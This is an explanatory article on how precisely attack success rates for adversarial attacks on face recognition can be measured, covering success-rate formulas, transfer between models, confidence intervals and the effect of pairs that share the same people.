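# How reliable are attack success rates measured on small sets of face pairs?

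## What does an attack success rate on identity pairs measure?

Face recognition software is used for verification and identification. In verification, it checks whether two images show the same person, as a phone does when it compares its camera image with the owner's stored one. In identification, it searches a gallery of known people for the best match to an image. Deep neural networks now do both with accuracies around 99% on common benchmarks, but a small deliberate change to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can alter their answer.

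Researchers produce such altered images, called adversarial examples, either to find a system's weak points before an intruder does or to protect people who post photographs online from systems that index faces without consent. Both groups need to know how often an alteration works, and most report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacked pairs on which the recognition system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Studies usually compute it on a few hundred to a thousand pairs of images.

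### From two photographs to a yes or no

Verification runs in four steps. First, a detector finds the face in the photograph. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), deployed systems then estimate five landmarks on the face, rotate and scale the picture until these fall on fixed positions, and crop away the rest. Next, a recognition model turns the crop, often only 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Training pushes embeddings of the same person together and those of different people apart.

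The third step compares the two embeddings, usually by their cosine similarity. If each embedding is pictured as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the last step, the system answers "same person" if the similarity is above a threshold and "different people" if it is below.

Some papers use distance instead, so a small value means a match. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of 15 ordinarily trained recognition models and two commercial services, uses the squared distance between embeddings scaled to length one. The two conventions are equivalent, since this squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The thresholds for the 15 models run from 1.083 to 1.683, or cosine similarities of about 0.46 to 0.16. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret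 without knowing the model and its threshold. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 would count as two people on one of these models and as one person on another, although both models classify more than 99% of ordinary test pairs correctly.

### Two attacks and their formulas

In an impersonation attack, the attacker takes images of two different people and alters one image so that the system accepts it as the other person, called the target person. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters an image of someone the system should recognise, so that the system no longer matches the image to that person.

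Write $x_i'$ for the altered image in pair $i$, $r_i$ for the image the system compares it with, $f$ for the attacked model's embedding, $\tau$ for the threshold and $N$ for the number of pairs. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{impersonation}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos\left(f(x_i'), f(r_i)\right) > \tau\right]$$

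$$\text{ASR}_{\text{dodging}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos\left(f(x_i'), f(r_i)\right) < \tau\right]$$

The formulas differ only in the direction of the inequality. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, give the same pair of formulas with distance in place of similarity, which reverses both inequalities. They also set a separate threshold for each attack. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) uses the cosine form of the impersonation formula and reports success rates of 54% on one model and 27% on another.

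Both formulas average zeros and ones, so they discard how far each similarity is from the threshold. For example, five impersonation attempts might have similarities of 0.71, 0.44, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.05, with a threshold of 0.40 (all invented numbers). Three succeed, so the ASR is 60%. The attempt at 0.39 counts as a failure just as the one at 0.05 does, and a slightly lower threshold would have made the rate 80%.

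The averaging also means that the rate can move only in steps. With 500 pairs the step is 0.2 percentage points, so a reader can quickly check whether a published rate is possible. In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked 500 pairs from each of two datasets. All six rates for their own method correspond to whole numbers of pairs; for example, 98.00% is 490 pairs and 93.20% is 466. The 53.50% that they list for an older method, GenAP, would be 267.5 pairs, so it must be based on some other number of outcomes. The comparison between the two methods is therefore a little less direct than the table suggests.

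Studies of dodging compare the altered image with different kinds of reference image. Yang and colleagues use a second photograph of the same person. Zhou and colleagues, in their dodging formula, and Parlayıcı and colleagues, in their main protocol, use the unaltered source image. A photograph has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, whereas two photographs taken on different days start lower because pose, light and age differ, which leaves the attack less similarity to remove. Dodging rates measured against different kinds of reference image are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same model.

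The system also gets some pairs wrong without any attack. Yang and colleagues' general formula counts every wrong answer on an attacked pair, even if the system was already wrong before the attack. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, avoided this problem by using only images that all their models recognised correctly, and Wang and colleagues applied a similar filter. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, report robust accuracy, the share of same-person pairs that the model still matches under attack, and their ASR is 100% minus this figure. On their smaller dataset of 156 pairs, one model failed to match four pairs (2.6%) before the attack. Any of those four that stay unmatched under attack count as successful attacks.

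An ASR has a definite meaning only together with a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. Neither formula includes the size of the change, but the rate depends heavily on it. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran one dodging attack on 300 photographs, raising the largest permitted change per pixel from 8 to 32 (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) increased the success rate from 3.2% to 96.3%. The attack of Dong and colleagues has no such limit. It starts from an image that already gets the wanted answer and gradually moves it closer to the original, keeping only versions that still work. Every finished image therefore succeeds and the ASR would always be 100%, so the paper reports the average remaining distortion instead.

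### Why the attacked model is often not the one the attacker used

An attacker who can inspect a recognition model can efficiently calculate which changes to an image would move its embedding in the right direction. Operators of real systems do not give attackers this access. Zhou and colleagues explain that attackers therefore usually prepare the image on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then submit it to the attacked model, hoping that the two share weaknesses. If the altered image also works on the attacked model, researchers say that the attack transfers. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) reports that recent methods concentrate on improving transfer because attackers may have no direct knowledge of the model they face.

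The choice of models can affect the success rate more than anything else in the design. In one baseline test, Zhou and colleagues used a compact model called MobileFace to alter images for 1,000 impersonation pairs, and all of them succeeded on that model. With the same pairs and altered images, the success rate was 65.4% on IRSE50, 6.7% on FaceNet and 4.4% on IR152.

To deal with this, privacy researchers have settled on rotating through the same four models. They prepare images on three, score them on the fourth, repeat this until each model has been held out, and report the mean. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), for example, reports an average of 85.90% over the four models for its impersonation attack. The mean is convenient for ranking methods, but it can hide a model on which the attack hardly works.

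Other studies query the attacked model directly instead of using surrogates. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the model's final answer. Wang and colleagues assume access to the embeddings, which give the attacker much more information, but they acknowledge that some commercial services return only a confidence score.

### Why the samples are small

Comparing two unaltered photographs takes one pass of each through the network, while attacking a pair can take thousands of passes or a separate optimisation. Ahmadieh and Karimian trained a new small add-on to an image generator for every pair, in 65 rounds. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries per image in their main experiments, but only 10,000 when attacking a commercial service, where they tested just ten pairs.

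Shapira and colleagues give the clearest account of computing time, which they say is why they stopped at 372 pairs. Their own attack took about 8 seconds per image on one graphics card, and the strongest earlier attack took about 79 seconds. Running every attack setting against a single model took roughly a day on one card, and they had seven models. Yang and colleagues used faster attacks, so they could test 6,000 pairs from one large dataset. At 79 seconds each, one image at a time, running a single setting on that many pairs would take five and a half days on one card.

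Studies also rely on precedent to set their sample sizes. Zhou and colleagues justify their 1,000 pairs as comparable to earlier work, Wang and colleagues take their 500 from the settings of a previous paper, and Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evaluations of similar size as well as the cost. None of them derives the number of pairs from a target precision.

The table lists four designs. The 2019 and 2022 rows are historical, as their attacks and models are no longer the strongest available. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) is a public collection of faces photographed in uncontrolled conditions, and CelebA-HQ is a collection of high-quality images. MegaFace and VGG-Face are also public collections.

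| Study | Year | Pairs | Distinct people in the pairs | Datasets | Attacked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (history) | 2019 | 500 dodging and 500 impersonation per dataset | Not stated | LFW, MegaFace | SphereFace, CosFace, ArcFace |
| Zhou and colleagues (history) | 2022 | 1,000 different-person pairs per dataset | Not stated | LFW, CelebA-HQ | FaceNet, MobileFace, IRSE50, IR152 |
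| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 500 different-person pairs per dataset | Not stated | LFW, CelebA-HQ | FaceNet, CosFace, ArcFace |
| Shapira and colleagues | 2026 | 216 and 156 same-person pairs | Not stated | LFW, VGG-Face | Seven, among them ResNet, RepVGG and a vision transformer |

As the fourth column shows, no study in the table reports how many different people appear in its verification pairs, although Dong and colleagues say that a separate identification test used 500 images of 500 different people. A thousand different-person pairs could include as many as 2,000 people or as few as 46, since 46 people can be paired in 1,035 ways. A sample that reuses the same few faces provides less information than its number of pairs suggests.

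### One percentage, three possible meanings

Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 98.00% for ArcFace on LFW, meaning that the attack succeeded on 490 of the 500 pairs in the sample. Unless there was a scoring error, the rate is exact for that sample.

Most readers also want to know the rate in the population that the pairs came from. This is the share of attacks that would have succeeded if the study had attacked every pair its selection procedure could have picked, with the same attack, model, threshold and limits. For the 98.00%, the population is pairs of different people in LFW, a public image collection, whose unaltered images the model handled correctly. It does not include passport photographs. Generalizing from the sample to the population is easiest to defend when a study picks its pairs at random, as Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both did. Dong and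 colleagues and Shapira and colleagues say only that they selected pairs, so their populations are harder to identify.

The risk to a deployed system is a third quantity, and it can differ greatly from the other two. Wang and colleagues had reached 95.00% on LFW by querying FaceNet directly. They then submitted images prepared on FaceNet to three commercial services, where the success rates were 3.5% on Face++, 0% on Aliyun and 6% on iFLYTEK. When they prepared the images on three models together, the rates rose to 75.5%, 5.5% and 19.5%. (These tests evidently did not use 500 images, since 3.5% of 500 is not a whole number.) The attack's success rate therefore ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the system and on how the researchers prepared the images, and the rate on an open model was a poor guide to the rates on the commercial services.

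Even when an attack success rate is measured on a commercial service, the risk also depends on how often anyone tries, how many attempts the operator allows, what other checks are in place, and whether the attacker can upload a file or has to stand in front of a camera. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, restrict their claims to digital images that an attacker submits electronically.

### Random error, systematic error and the confidence interval

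Random sampling error is the difference between the sample rate and the population rate that results from chance in which pairs are drawn. In a hypothetical example, an attack would succeed on exactly 40% of all the pairs in a collection. One team draws 500 pairs at random and finds a rate of 38.2%, while another draws its own 500 and finds 41.6%. Such errors occur even when neither team makes a mistake. They can fall on either side of the true rate, and they tend to shrink as the number of independent pairs grows.

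Systematic error does not shrink as the sample grows, because it comes from how a study selects or measures and pushes every repetition in the same direction. For example, many published evaluations resize the whole photograph to the model's input size and skip the alignment and cropping that a deployed system would perform. When Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a standard attack this way on 1,000 photographs, its dodging success rate was 54.8%. The rate fell by 30.5 percentage points when they put the same files through detection, alignment and cropping. Testing 10,000 photographs without these steps would have made the estimate more precise but left the error in place.

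A confidence interval accounts only for random error. It is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true population value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If a hundred teams each drew a sample and computed a 95% interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate, but no team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them.

Shapira and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling. They draw 216 pairs at random from their 216 LFW pairs, putting each one back before the next draw, and recompute the rate. They repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the results. They correctly describe the result as the uncertainty due to a finite evaluation set. They also say the relatively tight intervals give them confidence that the findings will hold at larger scales. That inference is reasonable for more pairs picked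 in the same way from the same two collections, provided the pairs are close to independent, but even a narrow interval doesn't support it for a different collection of faces.

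## How precise is a rate from a few hundred independent pairs?

Random error is easiest to calculate when every pair involves different people and the attack gets one trial on each, so that the outcome on one pair carries no information about the outcome on another. According to ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for measuring the error rates of biometric systems, n independent comparisons of different people require 2n people. An impersonation study with 500 such pairs needs 1,000 people, and a dodging study with 500 same-person pairs needs 500. Attack studies rarely report how many people they used, so the margins below are usually best cases, and the actual uncertainty may be larger.

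### From one pair to a margin of error

Suppose that an attack would succeed on a share $p$ of all the pairs in the population. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. A randomly drawn pair then scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so its mean score is $p$. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent scores add up, so the total score of $n$ pairs has variance $np(1-p)$. The ASR is that total divided by $n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. This leaves a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample rate and the population rate:

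$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Because the error shrinks with the square root of $n$, halving it takes four times as many pairs. Shapira and colleagues would have needed 864 LFW pairs instead of 216. The strongest earlier attack took 79 seconds per image, so running it with one setting on one model would have taken 19 hours instead of just under five.

By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores approximately follow the bell-shaped normal curve. 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors. The table gives this margin, in percentage points either side of the rate, for four sample sizes from published studies.

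| True rate | 156 pairs | 216 pairs | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 20% or 80% | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The last two rows are identical because swapping successes and failures leaves $p(1-p)$ unchanged. The margin in percentage points is widest for rates near 50%, but relative to the rate itself, it is much wider for low rates. A rate of 5% with a margin of 2.9 points has a range of about 2% to about 8%, nearly fourfold. Wang and colleagues report one of their rates on 500 pairs to two decimal places, as 93.20%, but its margin is about 2.2 points.

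The binomial formula uses a single chance of success, $p$. It still holds when some faces are easier to attack than others, as long as the study draws its pairs at random, because each draw then has the same overall chance $p$ of landing on a pair where the attack works. A study could also treat its pairs as fixed, each with its own chance of success. For this case, Cheng, Micheals and Lu (2010), in *Comparison of Confidence Intervals for Large Operational Biometric Data*, cite a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that, for a given average chance, the variance is greatest when all the chances are equal. So the binomial formula, if anything, overstates the random error.

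### Why the textbook interval fails near 0% and 100%

Nobody running a study knows $p$, so the textbook method puts the observed rate $\hat p$ in its place. The result is the Wald interval:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If an attack never succeeds, $\hat p$ and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the study had proved the attack harmless. The interval also has zero width at a 100% success rate. With only a few successes, it has some width but can extend below zero, as it does with one, two or three successes on 216 pairs.

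The interval also contains the true rate less often than its stated confidence level implies, though this is harder to see. When the rate is near zero and chance produces too few successes, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both too small. The interval is then centred too low and is too short to reach the true rate.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this happens. For a true rate of 0.5%, they found that the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because the number of successes must be a whole number. About 15% of samples contain exactly one success. The upper limit of the interval for those samples is just above 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592, so with 592 all of those intervals miss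 the true rate.

Coverage also jumps at less extreme rates, though by smaller amounts. With 100 observations, it is 95.2% for a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% for one of 10.7%. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage can fall to 87.0% even in very large samples that meet this condition.

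Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in tests of large language models, where small benchmarks have tens to hundreds of questions. Right and wrong answers can be modelled in the same way as successful and failed attacks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

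Their simulations also found that coverage was too low for the bootstrap, the resampling method that Shapira and colleagues use. The shortfall should be smaller with 216 pairs when the success rate is well away from 0% and 100%. But resampling doesn't help near those extremes. If the attack succeeds on all 216 pairs, every resample also shows 100% and the interval has no width. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) raise this objection for face verification specifically in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*. They recommend the Wilson interval, with an adjustment if the same people appear in more than one pair.

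### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval avoids plugging the observed rate into the standard error. It takes each possible true rate in turn, computes the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the limits directly. With $X$ successes and $z = 1.96$, they are

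$$\frac{X + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

If the pairs are independent, Wang and colleagues' 490 successes on 500 pairs give a 95% Wilson interval of 96.4% to 98.9%. Since $z^2$ is 3.84, the centre is (490 + 1.92) / 503.84, or 97.63%. The factor before the square root is 1.96 × 22.36 / 503.84 = 0.0870. The expression under the root is 0.98 × 0.02 + 3.84 / 2,000 = 0.0215, and its square root is 0.1467. The half-width is 0.0870 × 0.1467 = 0.0128, or 1.28 percentage points.

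The interval's centre is slightly below 98% because the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. Brown and colleagues note that adding exactly two of each and then using the Wald formula gives very similar results above 40 observations, and they recommend that method for such samples because it is simpler.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which $X$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which $X$ or fewer would have that probability. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every true rate and sample size, but it makes the interval wider, which Brown and colleagues call wasteful. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer the Wilson interval.

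The next table compares the three methods. The second row shows the result worked out above. The third shows the four same-person pairs, out of 156, that one of Shapira and colleagues' models failed to match before any attack. The other counts are invented.

| Successes | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 of 216 | 43.3–56.7% | 43.4–56.6% | 43.1–56.9% |
| 490 of 500 | 96.8–99.2% | 96.4–98.9% | 96.4–99.0% |
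| 4 of 156 | 0.1–5.0% | 1.0–6.4% | 0.7–6.4% |
| 0 of 216 | 0–0% | 0–1.7% | 0–1.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 19.0–81.0% | 23.7–76.3% | 18.7–81.3% |

The Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals nearly agree for a rate of 50% on 216 pairs, so the Wald interval is adequate for rates near 50%. For 4 of 156, the Wald limits are clearly too low. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson differ by at most a few tenths of a percentage point on the larger samples, so the choice between them rarely affects a conclusion.

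The exception is an attack that almost never or almost always works. Brown and colleagues calculate that Wilson coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is close to 0.18/$n$, which is about 0.035% for 500 pairs. At that rate, a single success puts the interval's lower limit above the true rate. For security claims about such attacks, the guaranteed coverage of Clopper-Pearson seems worth the wider interval.

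### When an attack never succeeds

A rate of 0% needs no software to interpret. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no success on $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, so

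$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if an attack fails on all n pairs, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/n. An attack that fails on all of 216 pairs could therefore have a true rate as high as about 1.4%, or 0.6% if it fails on all of 500. Similarly, an attack that succeeds on all 216 pairs could have a true rate as low as 98.6%. The table gives a higher limit of 1.7% for 0 of 216 because its two-sided intervals allow a 2.5% risk of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.

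Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the same rule when a report lists no complications. Wang and colleagues had a similar result in their commercial tests, a 0% success rate on Aliyun. The smallest number of images that fits all their commercial rates exactly is 200. If they used 200, a true rate of up to 1.5% would be compatible with that zero.

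The 3/n figure is an upper limit on the rate and a poor estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare interventions. An attack with no successes on 216 pairs has a higher limit than one with none on 500, but only because it was tested on fewer pairs.

### The rule of 30

Biometric testers usually measure small error rates, for which a margin of two percentage points is too wide to be useful. Their guidance therefore includes a second rule, which *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) credits to the speech researcher George Doddington. A test must produce at least 30 errors for testers to be 90% confident that the true error rate is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the observed rate. In ISO/IEC's example, 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials give an observed rate of 1% and a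 range from 0.7% to 1.3%.

When errors are rare, the standard error of their count is roughly the square root of the count, so the relative standard error is about one divided by that square root. A 90% confidence margin is 1.645 standard errors, so 30 errors give a margin of 1.645 divided by the square root of 30, or about 30%. ISO/IEC also require 11 errors for a 50% margin and 260 for a 10% margin.

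For an attack study, the relevant count is the number of successes or failures, whichever is smaller. Wang and colleagues' 98.00% success rate rests on ten failures, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Reaching 30 failures at a 2% failure rate would take about 1,500 pairs. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 600 pairs to produce 30 successes. The rule of requiring 30 of the rarer outcome is too lenient to be useful for rates near 50%, since 60 pairs would satisfy it.

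Cheng and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, question whether the rule of 30 is necessary. They tested fingerprint software on 120,000 people and had only 12 errors at a false-accept rate of 0.01%. Three ways of computing the interval still agreed closely, so they did not find the rule relevant to their tests. Their binomial interval, though, runs from 0.0043% to 0.0157%, or 57% either side of the estimate. Agreement between methods is evidence that the interval is correct, but the rule is about whether it is narrow enough to be useful.

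ISO/IEC instead caution that both rules overstate confidence because they assume a single source of variation. In biometric tests, people also differ in their individual error rates.

### How many pairs a wanted margin takes

Rearranging the margin formula gives the number of pairs needed for a margin $E$, written as a fraction:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

The true rate is unknown when planning a test, so the safe assumption is $p = 0.5$, which requires the most pairs. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 385 pairs, 3 points requires 1,068, 2 points requires 2,401 and 1 point requires 9,604. If earlier results suggest a rate near 5% or 95%, 457 pairs are enough for a margin of 2 points and 1,825 for 1 point.

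A team that wants to show that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time can instead use the rule of three, which requires 300 independent pairs with no successes. If there is one success, the team needs about 474 pairs, so a team that expects an occasional success should start with more than 300.

Under the standard, testers first set the accuracy they need and then collect enough data to reach it. Mansfield and Wayman add that enlarging a test eventually stops being worthwhile, because bias from the test conditions or the choice of people exceeds the random error. Attack studies can reach that point early. Parlayıcı and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, which would give a random margin of about 3 points if the outcomes were independent. Alignment and cropping made a difference of 30.5 points, about ten times that margin.

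## What changes when the pairs share people?

The margins so far apply only if nobody appears in more than one pair. Many impersonation studies break this condition by pairing hundreds of source images (the images that the attacker alters) with a handful of target people. Ahmadieh and Karimian took one source image of each of 1,000 people from each of two datasets but chose only five target people. They split the sources into five groups of 200 and assigned one target to each group, so each target appears in 200 of the 1,000 pairs per dataset. They followed the protocols of earlier papers, so other published rates probably also come from pairs that share targets.

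Two pairs with the same target person are not independent, because some people are easier to imitate than others. One target's embedding may lie close to those of many other people, so attacks from almost any source image succeed. Another target may have an unusual face, or the study may have picked an unrepresentative photograph.

In an invented example, attacks succeed 70% of the time on half of all target people and 30% of the time on the other half, so the overall rate is 50%. If an attack on a randomly chosen target succeeds, that person is more likely to be from the easier half, so a second attack on them has a 58% chance of success, and its result partly repeats the information from the first.

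### The design effect

The correlation $r$ between the outcomes of two pairs that share a target measures this repetition. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match. It equals the variance of the true success rates across targets, divided by $p(1-p)$. In the example, every target's rate is 20 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 0.04, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 0.16.

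Suppose a study attacks $m$ pairs with the same target. If they were independent, their total number of successes would have variance $m\,p(1-p)$. The correlation adds $r\,p(1-p)$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ways of picking a first and a second pair. The variance is therefore larger by a factor known as the design effect, and dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the effective sample size:

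$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With 200 pairs per target and a hypothetical correlation of 0.05 between pairs that share a target, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 1,000 pairs then give only as much precision as about 91 independent ones, and the margin of error for a rate of 50% grows from 3.1 to 10.3 percentage points. Such a small correlation has a large effect because it applies between each pair and 199 others. At an overall rate of 50%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in the targets' true rates.

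Adding source images barely helps. Doubling the sources to 2,000 with the same five targets raises the effective sample size only from 91 to 95, and no number of sources can raise it above 5 / 0.05 = 100. Spreading the original 1,000 sources over 50 targets would raise it to 513.

Biometric testers have long known about the problem. In *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates*, Atkinson and Schuckers (2004) adapted confidence intervals for a simple proportion to handle correlated results from the same person. They checked the intervals on data simulated from a beta-binomial distribution, in which each person has their own error rate.

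### How the design effect differs between studies

The same formula covers other designs if $m-1$ is replaced by the average number of other pairs that share a person with a given pair. Two studies from 2021 show how widely this number varies.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*, drew 500 same-person pairs from each of two datasets for dodging attacks. For impersonation, they shuffled one image of each pair among the other pairs, so that every new pair showed two different people. If the original pairs showed 500 different people, each person appears in exactly two impersonation pairs, and each pair shares a person with only two others, so the dependence is mild. Their dodging attack can reuse alterations computed for earlier images, so its outcomes may be related even when the pairs have nobody in common.

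*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses two face recognition protocols. The first is at the other extreme, with 1,000 source images of different people all directed at a single target person. The second has five target people and 1,000 source images, for 5,000 attacks in total.

The table compares these designs using the invented correlation of 0.05 for any two pairs that share a person. It includes the case of 46 people, who can form 1,035 pairs.

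| Design | Attacks | Other pairs sharing a person with each pair | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people in every pair | 500 | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| Byun and colleagues, impersonation | 500 | 2 | 1.1 | 455 |
| All pairings of 46 people | 1,035 | 88 | 5.4 | 192 |
| Ahmadieh and Karimian | 1,000 | 199 | 10.95 | 91 |
| Yang and colleagues (2021), one target | 1,000 | 999 | 50.95 | 20 |
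| Yang and colleagues (2021), five targets | 5,000 | 1,003 | 51.15 | 98 |

Five thousand attacks on five targets provide hardly more information than Ahmadieh and Karimian's 1,000. The single-target design has the further problem that it provides no information about how much targets differ. Its effective sample size is 20 only if the assumed correlation is right, which the study's own data cannot confirm.

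### How much do target persons differ?

The two 2021 protocols offer some evidence. DIM, one of the attacks that Yang and colleagues tested in both, optimises each image separately. Against MobileFace, it succeeded on 44.3% of attempts with the single target and 31.9% with the five targets. This gap of 12.4 points is about four times the 3.1-point margin that the first rate would have if it came from 1,000 independent pairs. Against FaceNet, the rates were closer, at 38.8% and 36.1%, so a target's difficulty seems to depend on the attacked model.

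If the single target was not one of the five, a gap of this size is typical when the targets' rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.05. This evidence is very rough because it comes from one comparison on the model with the largest gap. The success rate of the paper's own method against MobileFace fell from 83.5% to 67.8%. This drop is harder to interpret because the method trains one network for all five targets, which may be more difficult than training for one.

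Rates for individual targets would answer the question for a given study. Ahmadieh and Karimian's results table combines the five targets into one rate for each model and dataset, such as 63.40% for FaceNet on CelebA-HQ. The following per-target rates are therefore invented: 30%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 65%, each from 200 pairs.

The five targets' success rates have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 13.7 points. If all five had the same true rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points, so the targets clearly differ. Dividing 13.7 by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 6.1 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Student's t-distribution corrects for this with a multiplier of 2.78. The 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus 17 points, compared with 3 points if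 all 1,000 pairs were treated as independent.

Both margins are correct, but for different claims. The 3-point margin applies to the success rate against these five people, with new source images. The 17-point margin applies to the success rate against targets in general, assuming the study picked its five at random. Studies that present an attack as a threat to face recognition, or as protection for anyone who posts photographs, are making a claim about targets in general, so the 17-point margin is the relevant one.

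### The variance when everyone is compared with everyone

Averaging by target works when each source appears only once. If people recur on both sides of the pairs, the calculation needs a more general formula. Fogliato and colleagues derive one for ordinary errors on unaltered images. They consider $G$ people with $M$ images each and compare every image with every other. Write $\bar Y_{12}$ for the share of wrong acceptances among the comparisons between person 1 and person 2, and $\bar Y_{13}$ for the same share between person 1 and person 3. The variance of the estimated false-accept rate is then

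$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\text{FAR}}) = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_{12}) + \frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}\operatorname{Cov}(\bar Y_{12}, \bar Y_{13})$$

The first term is the variance that independent pairs of people would have. The second contains the covariance, which measures how strongly the results for two pairs move together when the pairs share one person. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and each pair shares a person with 96 others. The covariance therefore counts 96 times as much as the variance, and a correlation of about 1% doubles the total.

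The first term shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people, but the second shrinks only in proportion to that number, so the covariance dominates in larger tests. An interval that ignores the covariance becomes less reliable as the test grows, even though it gets narrower.

Same-person comparisons are simpler because each involves only one person. The variance of the false-reject rate (the share of unaltered same-person pairs that the system wrongly rejects) is therefore the variance of the individual people's rates divided by $G$. A dodging study with several photographs per person can likewise average the outcomes for each person and treat those averages as its sample. Fogliato and colleagues found that collecting more than 10 to 15 images per person adds little precision.

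The covariance can be estimated from data by taking every two pairs that share one person, multiplying the two results' deviations from the overall rate, and averaging the products. Leaving out one person at a time and measuring how much the rate changes gives exactly the same variance estimate, after a small correction.

They then turn the variance into an effective sample size and use it in the Wilson interval in place of the number of comparisons:

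$$n^{*} = \max\left\{\frac{\widehat{\text{FAR}}\,(1-\widehat{\text{FAR}})}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\widehat{\text{FAR}})},\ \left\lfloor \frac{G}{2} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

The second entry is a lower limit, because $G$ people can always form $G/2$ pairs with nobody in common, rounded down if $G$ is odd. This limit matters most when there are no errors. For example, fifty people with five images each provide 30,625 different-person comparisons. If none is a wrong acceptance, the estimated variance is also zero, so the lower limit of 25 applies. The Wilson interval then extends to 13.3%, whereas treating all 30,625 comparisons as independent would give an upper limit of about 0.01%.

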